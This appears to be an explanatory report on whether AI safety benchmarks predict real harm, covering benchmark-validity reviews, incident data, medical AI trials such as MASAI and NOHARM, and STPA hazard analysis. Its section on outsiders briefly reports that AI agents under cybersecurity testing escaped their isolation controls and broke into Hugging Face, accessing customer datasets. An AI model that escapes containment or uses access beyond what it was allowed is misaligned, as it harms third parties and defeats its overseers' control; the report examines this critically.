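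A high score is good evidence that a model can solve problems of this kind, but weaker evidence that it reasons well in general. Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same type, so they had probably seen the original questions in training, which makes the evidence of general reasoning weaker still.

Researchers can use correlations to check one part of construct validity. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, tests that measure the same quality should correlate more strongly with one another than with tests that measure something else. But a correlation between tests doesn't show that any of them predicts harm.

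Bean and colleagues looked for benchmarks among 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and a first screening by a language model left 522 papers. A team of 29 experts read these, kept 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each. They found that:

- 78.2 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness"
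- 53.4 per cent gave evidence that the benchmark was valid
- 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results
- fewer than 10 per cent used complete tasks from the real world.

Second reviewers checked 46 of the papers, and the average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means the two reviewers gave the same answer about 76 per cent of the time. The percentages are therefore rough, although the shortage of real-world tasks is too large to be the result of errors in classifying the papers. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Searching for the word "benchmark" would also have missed most studies that observe people using a model.

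### Capability, human interaction and wider effects

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier framework that also covers those studies. It sorts evaluations into three layers by how much of the setting they take into account. For misinformation, a capability test checks whether a model produces false statements, and a human interaction test checks whether readers believe them. A systemic impact test looks for effects on society, such as a loss of trust in the news.

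Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected the evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and sorted them into three layers. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that 85.6 per cent tested capability, 9.1 per cent human interaction and 5.3 per cent systemic impact. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, followed up with a systematic search of academic databases and companies' documents. They labelled more than 200 evaluations published between 2018 and December 2023, and again found few that tested anything beyond the model's output. They searched only in English, and both reviews predate today's leading models. Newer reviews sort evaluations differently, so they can't show whether the shares have changed.

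A count of evaluations also exaggerates the imbalance in effort between testing capability and studying users. Suppose a capability benchmark costs $20,000 to build and a study of real users costs $200,000. A field that spent equally on both would produce ten benchmarks for every study, so benchmarks would make up 91 per cent of its evaluations.

Reported incidents give a rough idea of where harm arises. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and studied 1,901 of them in detail, all involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. Language models coded each incident, including its layer in Weidinger and colleagues' framework, and agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100.

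| Layer | Evaluations up to October 2023 | Incidents, 2016 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 85.6% | 58% |
| Human interaction | 9.1% | 25% |
| Systemic impact | 5.3% | 17% |

The incident shares are calculated from 1,107, 472 and 315 incidents, excluding a handful that the paper sets aside. About four in ten incidents fell outside the capability layer, compared with fewer than 15 per cent of the evaluations. The comparison is loose because the incidents include events such as Tesla crashes, while the evaluations cover only generative AI. The databases also depend on press coverage, which favours sudden events. A slow loss of trust in the news may never produce an incident, so the last row may understate systemic harm.

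### What the scores record

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They coded which risks each one covers, how it expresses risk and how it connects its scores to the real world. They found that 170 of them (81 per cent) test only for known risks that the designers defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. These benchmarks can miss risks that the designers did not anticipate.

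Most of the benchmarks (166) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their grades. Benchmarks that don't grade harm have the same weakness as an unweighted error rate. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative rather than precise.

They also point out that a refusal rate ignores how often people make each kind of request. They suggest a correction:

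calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and use a public collection of real conversations to estimate how common each request is. The last column below shows the result multiplied by a million.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Answered requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
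| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The paper prints different results for the last two rows, but those results don't follow from its formula. The model refused sexual requests at a slightly higher rate than violent ones, yet it would answer about six times as many sexual requests. The 11 answers about self-harm could still do more damage than all the others combined.

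The potential harm from a model also depends on how many people use it. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses in 12.5 per cent of scenarios about suicide attempts. They nevertheless estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from the OpenAI model, because they assumed that ChatGPT reaches 59 per cent of the relevant teenagers and Claude 3 per cent. Neither the failure rates nor the harm estimates measure how many teenagers were actually harmed. The estimated totals should matter to a health authority deciding where to act first, but a parent choosing between the two models should care about the failure rates, which are equal.

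Published evaluations also rarely test longer conversations. In Yu and colleagues' review, 143 benchmarks judge a single reply to a single prompt. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) adds that the few tests with longer conversations mostly imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. A chatbot could pass every single-reply test and still gradually reinforce a user's delusion over a month of daily conversations.

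*Measuring What Matters* by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), not to be confused with Bean and colleagues' similarly titled paper, provides the most direct evidence on whether measures connect to harm. They extracted 791 measures of fairness, privacy and other ethical principles from 257 computing papers, nearly all published by August 2023. Of these measures, 57.3 per cent assess the model, 42.6 per cent its output and 25.4 per cent how users interact with the output, with some measures counted more than once. Only 26.9 per cent come with a criterion for judging the result. With the rest, developers can wait until they have the result to decide what is good enough.

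Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Hardly anyone seems to have checked for such a link, so the measures may still predict harm. The coding also involved judgement. Two researchers independently coded the first 100 measures and settled their differences, but the lead author coded most of the rest.

### People who never used the system

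None of these reviews counts the evaluations that concern third parties, but some of their other figures help. Evaluations quite often cover people whom a system screens. Fairness accounts for 367 of Rismani and colleagues' 791 measures, and many of those compare how a system treats different groups, for instance when approving loans for applicants who didn't choose the software. Bias benchmarks similarly cover people a model writes about, and many privacy measures cover people whose records are in the training data.

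The people affected mostly appear as statistics about a model. Of the fairness measures, 87.5 per cent assess the model or its output. They can show, for example, that one group gets fewer loans, but not what happened to the families who were turned down.

People impersonated or harassed with AI are much harder to find in published evaluations. Rismani and colleagues found no measures of technology-facilitated violence among 231 measures of harm to relations between people. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, recommends checking that people have consented before a system depicts them. An ordinary content filter can't check consent by examining a picture, because the same harmless-looking portrait may be a gift or a tool for bullying.

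It is unclear what share of victims are third parties. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that the people harmed are often not users. Their own examples include people defrauded through deepfake advertisements on Facebook. By contrast, *AI Harmonics* (2025) found that users and "vulnerable groups" suffered the most incidents in its data. The two findings could both be right, since a vulnerable person need not be a user.

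An evaluation can also harm outsiders while it is running. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry into the incident by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. California alleges that about 700 agents attacked the platform over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said that the incident hadn't affected customer data, though it may have meant its own customers' data. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's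 attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit targets a problem facing "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The known damage to a company and its customers' data counts as harm only if the term covers more than injury, but a score for the agents' hacking skills would leave that damage out.

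### Why developers test capability first

Developers have good reasons to test capability first. They change a model many times before releasing it, and Weidinger and colleagues note that capability tests help to guide those changes. A fixed set of questions gives results quickly, and developers can run it again on the next version. Exact matching, which needs no human judge, does at least part of the scoring in 81.3 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed. A study of whether people come to rely too much on a chatbot may take months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.

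Some harms are also impossible to observe before release. Nobody can measure how a model affects public trust while only its developers are using it, and the developer of a general-purpose model may not know whether a hospital or a games company will adopt it. Capability tests can still give an early warning. If a model often invents drug doses during testing, for example, its developer can tell before release that it could harm patients.

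Commercial pressure also affects what developers evaluate. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others mentioned a lack of staff and of reliable methods. An interviewee said that companies focus on toxic output because they already treat it as a risk to their reputation, and have less to lose from bias or uneven performance.

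The team also scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. Scores ran from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one, on seven subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The true gap could be larger, because the paper's quarterly figures imply an average of only about 0.56 for the 186 release reports. It could also be smaller, because the team found outside studies by searching for each subject, so a study of bias probably didn't get a zero for ignoring privacy, as a developer's report did.

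Only 15 of the 186 release reports covered the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content, and outsiders can't easily fill that gap because they have little access to the information. The scores measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. Reuel and colleagues also excluded effects on people and society that depend on how a model is used, so their figures don't measure how often developers study those effects.

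Company filings suggest that outside pressure changes what developers report. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had told investors about the type of risk behind each incident. Companies had disclosed it for 67 per cent of system failures, which can cost them money directly, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. For harms like discrimination and toxic content, the share of incidents whose type of risk was missing from the filings fell from 85 per cent before 2024 to 3 per cent afterwards. New regulation and the release of ChatGPT may both have contributed, but the data can't separate their effects. Filings are not safety tests, and the sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI, so this is only indirect evidence about evaluations.

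Once millions of people use a system, the difficulty of observing harm is a weaker excuse for not measuring it. The developer then has records of real conversations, which could show where users run into trouble. The records will show much less about harm to people who took no part in those conversations, such as someone whose face a stranger put into a fake photograph.

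## Medical studies that compare test scores with results for patients and the public

In medicine, researchers can score an AI system on a task and then find out what happened to the people it affected. Hospitals keep records of diagnoses and treatments, so a researcher can check whether patients with low risk scores were ill. Crash statistics provide similar data for cars, but the human baseline is an estimate. Medical researchers can measure the baseline directly by randomly dividing patients into a group whose doctors use the system and a group whose doctors don't.

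Four studies use different methods to compare test scores with results for people. Only one randomised real patients and recorded who later fell ill.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra help, such as additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) checked one widely used algorithm against the records of about 50,000 patients at a large teaching hospital, roughly 6,000 of whom were Black.

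The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care about equally well for Black and White patients. But among patients with the same risk score, the Black patients were considerably sicker.

This gap arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of care. Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on White patients who are equally ill. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care a year for a White patient and $1,400 for a Black patient. A White patient with three illnesses costs $6,000, and a Black patient with four costs $5,600. If the programme admits everyone whose predicted cost is above $5,800, it will admit the healthier patient and leave out the sicker one even when the predictions are perfect.

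Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those whose scores qualified them for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise this share to 46.5 per cent, based on a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. The researchers also worked with the algorithm's maker to train a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. With this version, the excess of chronic illness among Black patients compared with White patients at the same risk score fell by 84 per cent.

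The study measured illness by recorded diagnoses, which may miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, so the real gap could have been larger. It shows that the algorithm directed help away from people who needed it more, but not how much this harmed them, because it didn't track their health afterward.

### Chatbots and members of the public

Chatbots do very well on medical exam questions. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmark papers described earlier, ran a randomised trial with colleagues to test whether this knowledge helps people who aren't doctors. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes its design and main result.

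Researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave each one of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* In one scenario, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. In another, a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do next, such as seeing a general practitioner or going to an emergency department. Some used a chatbot, while a control group relied on other methods, such as an online search or their own judgement.

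The chatbots performed well on standard tests without human users, but participants who used them made no better decisions than the control group. In terms of construct validity, the scores supported the claim that the models knew medicine, but not that they would help the public.

The researchers found several reasons for this. Users often didn't know what information the chatbot needed. Small changes in the wording of a question could produce very different answers, and many replies combined good and bad advice that users couldn't tell apart.

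An invented example shows why a better model may not solve the problem. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice 90 per cent of the time when it has all the important facts, and never otherwise. Users provide those facts 60 per cent of the time, and they follow the right advice 70 per cent of the time when they get it. Users then make the right decision in 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 38 per cent of cases. Raising the chatbot's accuracy to 99 per cent would increase this to only 42 per cent. A chatbot that asked about missing facts could improve the result much more, but an exam that supplies all the facts can't measure that ability.

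The participants worked from written scenarios and were not ill themselves. Someone with a real headache can answer questions that a scenario doesn't cover, and has a stronger reason to keep asking. The trial also measured decisions rather than injuries. Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, warned that asking a chatbot about symptoms "can be dangerous". Wrong advice can be, but the chatbot users did no better than the control group, which shows a lack of benefit and not that chatbots made decisions worse overall. Developers have released several generations of models since the trial, and some may be better at asking questions.

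An earlier trial with doctors had a similar result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a model from 2023. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent by itself. Doctors with access to it scored 76 per cent and those without scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Scoring recommendations by potential harm

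A benchmark can come closer to measuring harm by grading each mistake by what it could do to a patient. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) did this with 100 real cases in which a doctor at Stanford had asked a specialist for advice. They altered details to protect the patients' privacy and added ten variations of each case, making 1,100 tasks. The figures below come from the 2026 version of the paper unless otherwise stated.

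For each case, the researchers listed the actions a model might plausibly recommend, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. There were 4,249 in all. Three doctors independently rated each action from 1 to 9:

| Rating | Meaning | A model makes an error if it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | The benefits outweigh the harm | Leaves the action out |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Makes no harmful error either way |
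| 1 to 3 | The harm outweighs the benefits | Recommends the action |

An error was mild if the rating was 3 or 7, moderate if it was 2 or 8, and severe if it was 1 or 9. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed. Another language model then compared each answer with the list. Its judgments matched those of doctors about as closely as the doctors' judgments matched one another.

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) summarises the newest version, which covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical references before they answer. The share of cases with at least one potentially severe error ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 per cent. More than 80 per cent of severe errors were omissions, such as a failure to recommend a critical test.

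Recommending nothing would have led to potentially severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems. This supports Wu and colleagues' argument that delaying useful advice can also hurt people. But a doctor without AI would normally still do something, so it would be better to compare the systems with what the doctor would have done.

The high share of omissions partly reflects the scoring. In the first version of the study, omissions made up 76.6 per cent of the models' severe errors and 63.9 per cent of those made by a program that chose actions at random. The grader also often counts an action as missing if the answer only implies it. If a model fails to mention a test that the doctor would have ordered anyway, the omission has no effect. Wu and colleagues say that their rates do not estimate how often real patients would be harmed.

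Unlike an ordinary error rate, the overall score accounts for severity, weighting mild, moderate and severe errors in the ratio 1:8:24. The researchers chose these weights because they produced stable rankings, not because they had evidence that a severe error does 24 times as much damage as a mild one. The weights are therefore more useful for ranking models than for estimating total harm.

#### How closely the scores follow other benchmarks

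In the first version of their study, Wu and colleagues compared safety scores with ordinary benchmarks for 31 models, which newer ones have since overtaken. Safety scores correlated at 0.61 with the science test GPQA-Diamond and at 0.64 with LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. Squaring these correlations gives the shared variation, so each benchmark accounted for only about 40 per cent of the variation in safety.

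The researchers call this correlation moderate and conclude that safety needs its own measurement. But Ren and colleagues found that capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only 0.68 on average, so by that standard NOHARM scores track capability fairly closely. More surprisingly, safety did not correlate significantly with MedQA, a test of medical exam questions. This may be because most recent models do so well on such tests that their scores barely differ.

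A company can also use a harm score in its advertising. Doximity, which runs a professional network for American doctors, announced in October that its clinical tool had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on NOHARM. The announcement, *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026), doesn't mention how often the tool made severe errors. A hospital needs that rate to decide whether the tool is safe enough, because the best of several systems may still be too dangerous.

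Safety scores can also hide harm to healthy people. The health software company Cortico tested whether models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, recognise which patients need urgent care. The six best missed 1.9 to 2.5 per cent of serious cases, but treated 27 to 29 per cent of harmless ones as more urgent than they were. If 10,000 people asked for advice and 200 had a serious problem, a model with these error rates would miss four or five of the serious cases and send more than 2,600 other people to seek care they didn't need. If they all went to the same emergency department, seriously ill patients would wait longer.

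#### A trial with practising doctors

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues tested whether AI improves doctors' plans on the same cases. Each of 101 doctors worked through six cases: two without AI, two with a chat assistant running GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Because every doctor worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between doctors affected the comparison less than they would have with separate groups.

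Doctors wrote significantly better plans with the assistant. This contrasts with the GPT-4 trial, although it tested an older model and scored diagnostic reasoning rather than treatment plans. NOHARM also rewards complete plans, and a chatbot can easily list many things to consider.

Even so, many of the doctors made little use of the assistant, and they often left out appropriate recommendations it had given them. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the assistant did. As in the Oxford trial, the model's performance alone poorly predicted how much it helped the people using it. No patient received treatment based on these plans, so the trial measured only potential harm.

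### Breast screening and the cancers it misses

Researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial followed patients for long enough to count cancers that screening had missed. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

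An early measure of success was the number of cancers detected. Sánchez reports that the radiologists found 5.0 per 1,000 women without AI and 6.4 with it, and that AI reduced their reading work by 44 per cent. Finding more cancers is encouraging, but it doesn't necessarily mean that fewer women come to harm. Some tumours would never have caused symptoms, and detecting them, which doctors call overdiagnosis, can expose women to surgery and other treatment for no benefit.

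The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years if no further screening is scheduled. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* notes that they are typically more aggressive than other breast cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the results for 105,915 women:

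| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (larger tumours) | 38 | 48 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a reduction of 12 per cent. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the reduction may be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also calls the reduction nonsignificant.

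The trial was designed to test only whether the interval cancer rate with AI would be at most 20 per cent higher than without it. The upper limit of 18 per cent met that standard. The data make it unlikely that AI support causes more than about three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women. This is strong evidence that a screening programme can use the software to save radiologists' time without missing many more cancers.

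It's weaker evidence that women are better off. Radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The remaining 1.2 might have come to light at a later screening, or might never have caused symptoms. The improvement in sensitivity doesn't settle this, because sensitivity is calculated as:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

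About two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers, and would have occurred even if all the extra cancers had been harmless. The expert panel considers a real benefit more likely because most of the extra tumours were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

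#### Other screening trials in 2026

A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to decide who should have an extra scan. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on its 1,315 participants, who had normal mammograms but a high risk rating from the software. Some of them had an MRI scan. Over 27 months, 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group had either an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres, or cancer in the lymph nodes, compared with 26.1 per 1,000 in the group without the scan.

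If the two groups were about the same size, that would be roughly three women compared with 17. The trial supports the idea that a risk score can identify women who benefit from an MRI. It doesn't confirm MASAI's results, because it tested a different use of AI. It also doesn't show that selecting women by AI score works better than existing methods, such as selecting those with dense breasts, because every participant had a high AI score. The researchers compare their results with those of an earlier trial that selected women by breast density, but the women in the two trials may have differed in other ways.

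A trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further than MASAI in replacing human readers. The software labelled low-risk examinations as normal without any radiologist reading them, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The researchers assessed each of the 31,301 women's examinations by two strategies in parallel. This paired design needs fewer participants because it tests both strategies on the same women. But if doctors follow up a suspicious result from either strategy, the design can't fully show what would happen to women under one strategy alone.

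### What the designs can show

| Study | People or cases | Comparison | Closest measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obermeyer and colleagues | Records of about 50,000 patients | Black and White patients with the same score | Illness among people who miss out on help |
| University of Oxford | 1,298 people with written scenarios | Decisions with and without a chatbot | Wrong decisions |
| Wu and colleagues | 100 altered real cases, 101 doctors | AI systems, and doctors with and without AI | Errors that experts consider dangerous |
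| Gommers and colleagues | 105,915 women | Screening with and without AI | Interval cancers |

Researchers can quickly analyse existing records to see who is worse off under a system. Obermeyer and colleagues found a disparity in this way that didn't show in an average accuracy score. A randomised trial could also have missed it if the researchers had reported only the total benefit. But records alone are less suited to establishing a system's effects, because patients who get extra help usually differ from those who don't.

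Randomised experiments with written cases can establish cause, and a research team can repeat them with a new model within weeks. These experiments can't show how often a wrong decision leads to an injury, because a patient may get worse and see a doctor anyway, or a pharmacist may notice a dangerous prescription.

Only a trial with real patients includes these later steps, and even that may measure only a proxy for patients' health. Sánchez describes a trial in 685 patients in which AI support raised the share of colonoscopies that found a precancerous growth from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. The improvement was mostly in growths smaller than 10 millimetres, and the trial didn't measure whether fewer people got bowel cancer. A trial can also end before harm appears. In a before-and-after study, doctors who had become used to AI found growths in 22.4 per cent of colonoscopies without it, down from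 28.4 per cent before they started using it. Other changes could explain the decline, but a trial comparing care with and without AI over a few months wouldn't detect a gradual loss of skill.

### Slow trials and fast-changing software

The MASAI trial randomised its first woman in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026, almost five years later. Much of that time was unavoidable because cancers that screening had missed needed time to appear.

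*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version that MASAI used with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent, and to 44.5 per cent of interval cancers, compared with 45.0 per cent for the old version. The update therefore flagged more of the cancers that radiologists had already found, but no more of those they had missed. A supplier that published only the first figure would give a misleading impression of progress. The comparison doesn't show how many interval cancers would occur with the new version, because that also depends on how radiologists respond to its scores.

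Chatbots change much faster. GPT-5.4 was the strongest model available to Wu and colleagues for their trial in April 2026, and by October Doximity was comparing its tool with newer models. By the end of a five-year trial of a chatbot, nobody would still be using the version tested.

Delaying a system's release can also harm patients. At MASAI's best estimate, AI screening would result in about 210 fewer interval cancers per million women screened, a reduction that a country would forgo by waiting. At the upper limit of the confidence interval, AI screening would result in about 320 more, which waiting would prevent. Before the trial, nobody knew which was closer to the truth. Releasing a system to everyone at once also makes it harder to find out, because no comparable group remains without it.

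A programme can reduce this conflict by expanding in stages. MASAI's researchers analysed the first 80,033 women before the final results and found no sign that screening with AI detected fewer cancers. That was a reasonable basis for continuing the trial, though not for claiming that women were healthier. After the trial, the supplier could test each new version of the software on the stored mammograms, including those of women who later had interval cancers. A version that missed cancers the previous version had flagged would need closer examination, and a major change in how radiologists used the software would justify a new trial.

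Repeated experiments with people can fill part of the gap for chatbots. Researchers could keep the same scenarios and recruit new participants for each major release, which would show whether chatbots with better exam scores had begun to help people make better decisions. This would work only if developers kept the scenarios out of the training data. Wu and colleagues guard against this problem by keeping 70 per cent of their cases private. When they trained a small model on the public cases, it did nearly perfectly on those but clearly worse on the private ones.

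Trials that count actual injuries would need many more people. Suppose a chatbot's advice leads to one serious injury per 10,000 users, and a new version halves that rate. Researchers would need about 470,000 users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. A popular chatbot has enough users for researchers to reach that number quickly, but getting their consent and linking their conversations to medical records would be harder.

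Cost is less of an obstacle when a trial can build on care people already receive. In November 2026, England launched a £10 million trial of AI in breast screening, due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). That is about £14 per woman. Recruitment has begun, as The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports.

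Even a trial of that size may not settle whether AI reduces interval cancers. At the rates seen in Sweden, researchers would need about 590,000 women in each group for an 80 per cent chance of confirming a 12 per cent reduction. With 350,000 in each, the chance would be just under 60 per cent. It would be somewhat higher in England, where screenings are three years apart and more cancers appear between them. If a supplier updates its software during the trial, the researchers will have to keep using the old version or combine results from two different systems.

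## Methods that start from losses

A medical trial can take five years to count missed cancers, and a crash rate counts only people who have already been hurt, so developers also need ways to find dangers before release. In Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they begin with the losses they want to prevent and work down towards the software, so that every requirement traces back to a loss.

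### STPA on a delivery robot

Suppose a company runs delivery robots on city pavements. The specification requires a robot to stop whenever anyone comes within 1.5 metres, and to wait until the way is clear. One robot is waiting to cross a road at a dropped kerb, the ramp between the pavement and a pedestrian crossing. A wheelchair user coming from the other side reaches the ramp and can't get past. The robot stays put because she is close to it, and she is stuck in the road until it moves. It hasn't touched anyone, and it has met its specification by following a rule that depends on people being able to walk round a stopped robot.

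Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, divide the analysis into four steps. In the first, analysts list losses, hazards and constraints. A loss is anything that stakeholders find unacceptable, from a death to a failed mission. The robot company might list two:

- L-1: death or injury of anyone on the pavement or road
- L-2: failure to deliver an order.

The word "anyone" in L-1 matters because it includes the wheelchair user, who is not among the handbook's examples of stakeholders (users, producers, customers and operators). The handbook's sample list of losses does include injury to people in general, but the handbook lets management, regulators or customers define the losses. A company could therefore list only injuries to its customers and then carry out every later step correctly without protecting her.

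Hazard has a narrower meaning in STPA than elsewhere. It is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, and that the designers can do something about. Traffic is not a hazard in this sense because the company doesn't control it. The robot's hazards could be:

- H-1: a robot blocks the only step-free way off a road (leads to L-1)
- H-2: a robot moves too close to a person (leads to L-1).

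The handbook warns against listing faulty parts at this stage, because that narrows the search too early. In this case, no part is faulty. Analysts then rewrite each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as "a robot must not block the only step-free way off a road".

In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. Here a remote operator can direct the robot's software, which starts or stops the motors. The cameras send data to the software, and the software sends fault reports to the operator. The diagram shows that the operator never learns that someone is stuck when the robot is waiting as designed, because waiting is not a fault.

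The third step is to check each command for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command "stop", the result might be:

| What the software does | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't give the command | The robot keeps going with a person in its path | H-2 |
| Gives the command | The robot stops on a ramp while someone is crossing towards it | H-1 |
| Gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot brakes only when it has reached the person | H-2 |
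| Ends it too soon or continues it too long | The robot stays on the ramp when someone needs to get past | H-1 |

An ordinary test of whether the robot stops for people would cover the two H-2 rows but not the other two, which contain the wheelchair user's problem.

The last step is to work out why these things could happen. Perhaps the software treats her as an obstacle that will eventually move, and its map doesn't show ramps. Analysts also look for cases where the right command has no effect, such as when the software commands the robot to reverse but people standing behind it block the way.

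If the crossing is 8 metres wide, a powered wheelchair travelling at 4 miles per hour takes about 4.5 seconds to cross it, so the company can now require a robot on a ramp to clear the ramp within four seconds of anyone starting to cross towards it. To test this, engineers could have a wheelchair user cross towards a robot while several people stand close behind the robot. If the robot fails, the simplest remedy may be to make robots wait further back from the kerb. Once the robots are in service, the company can count how often one fails to clear a ramp in time, per 100,000 encounters with someone crossing.

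### Comparisons with older methods

Most safety analysts use older methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start with an unwanted event and trace it back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Leveson, who invented STPA, and her colleagues compared it with the standard aviation process on an aircraft's wheel brakes, and reported that STPA found hazards the standard process had omitted. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) ran a fairer test, described in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, with 21 students in three groups. Each group used STPA and two other methods, each on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system).

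| Method | Share of all safety requirements reported | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about 36 per cent more requirements than FMEA in 23 per cent more time. But the shares in the first column add up to 100 per cent because they cover only the requirements the students wrote down. They don't show how many of the requirements each system needed were missed. The comparison also rests on nine group results from people with little experience of safety analysis.

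A study of one car's collision avoidance system found less difference. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, list 21 hazards from FMEA and 22 from STPA, and judge the results similar. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards match 11 of the STPA ones, because STPA described two of them more broadly. That leaves eight that only FMEA found, including an attacker posing as a measuring device, and 11 that only STPA found, including several kinds of unnecessary braking. (The paper's diagram gives nine for STPA alone, but its detailed matching gives 11.)

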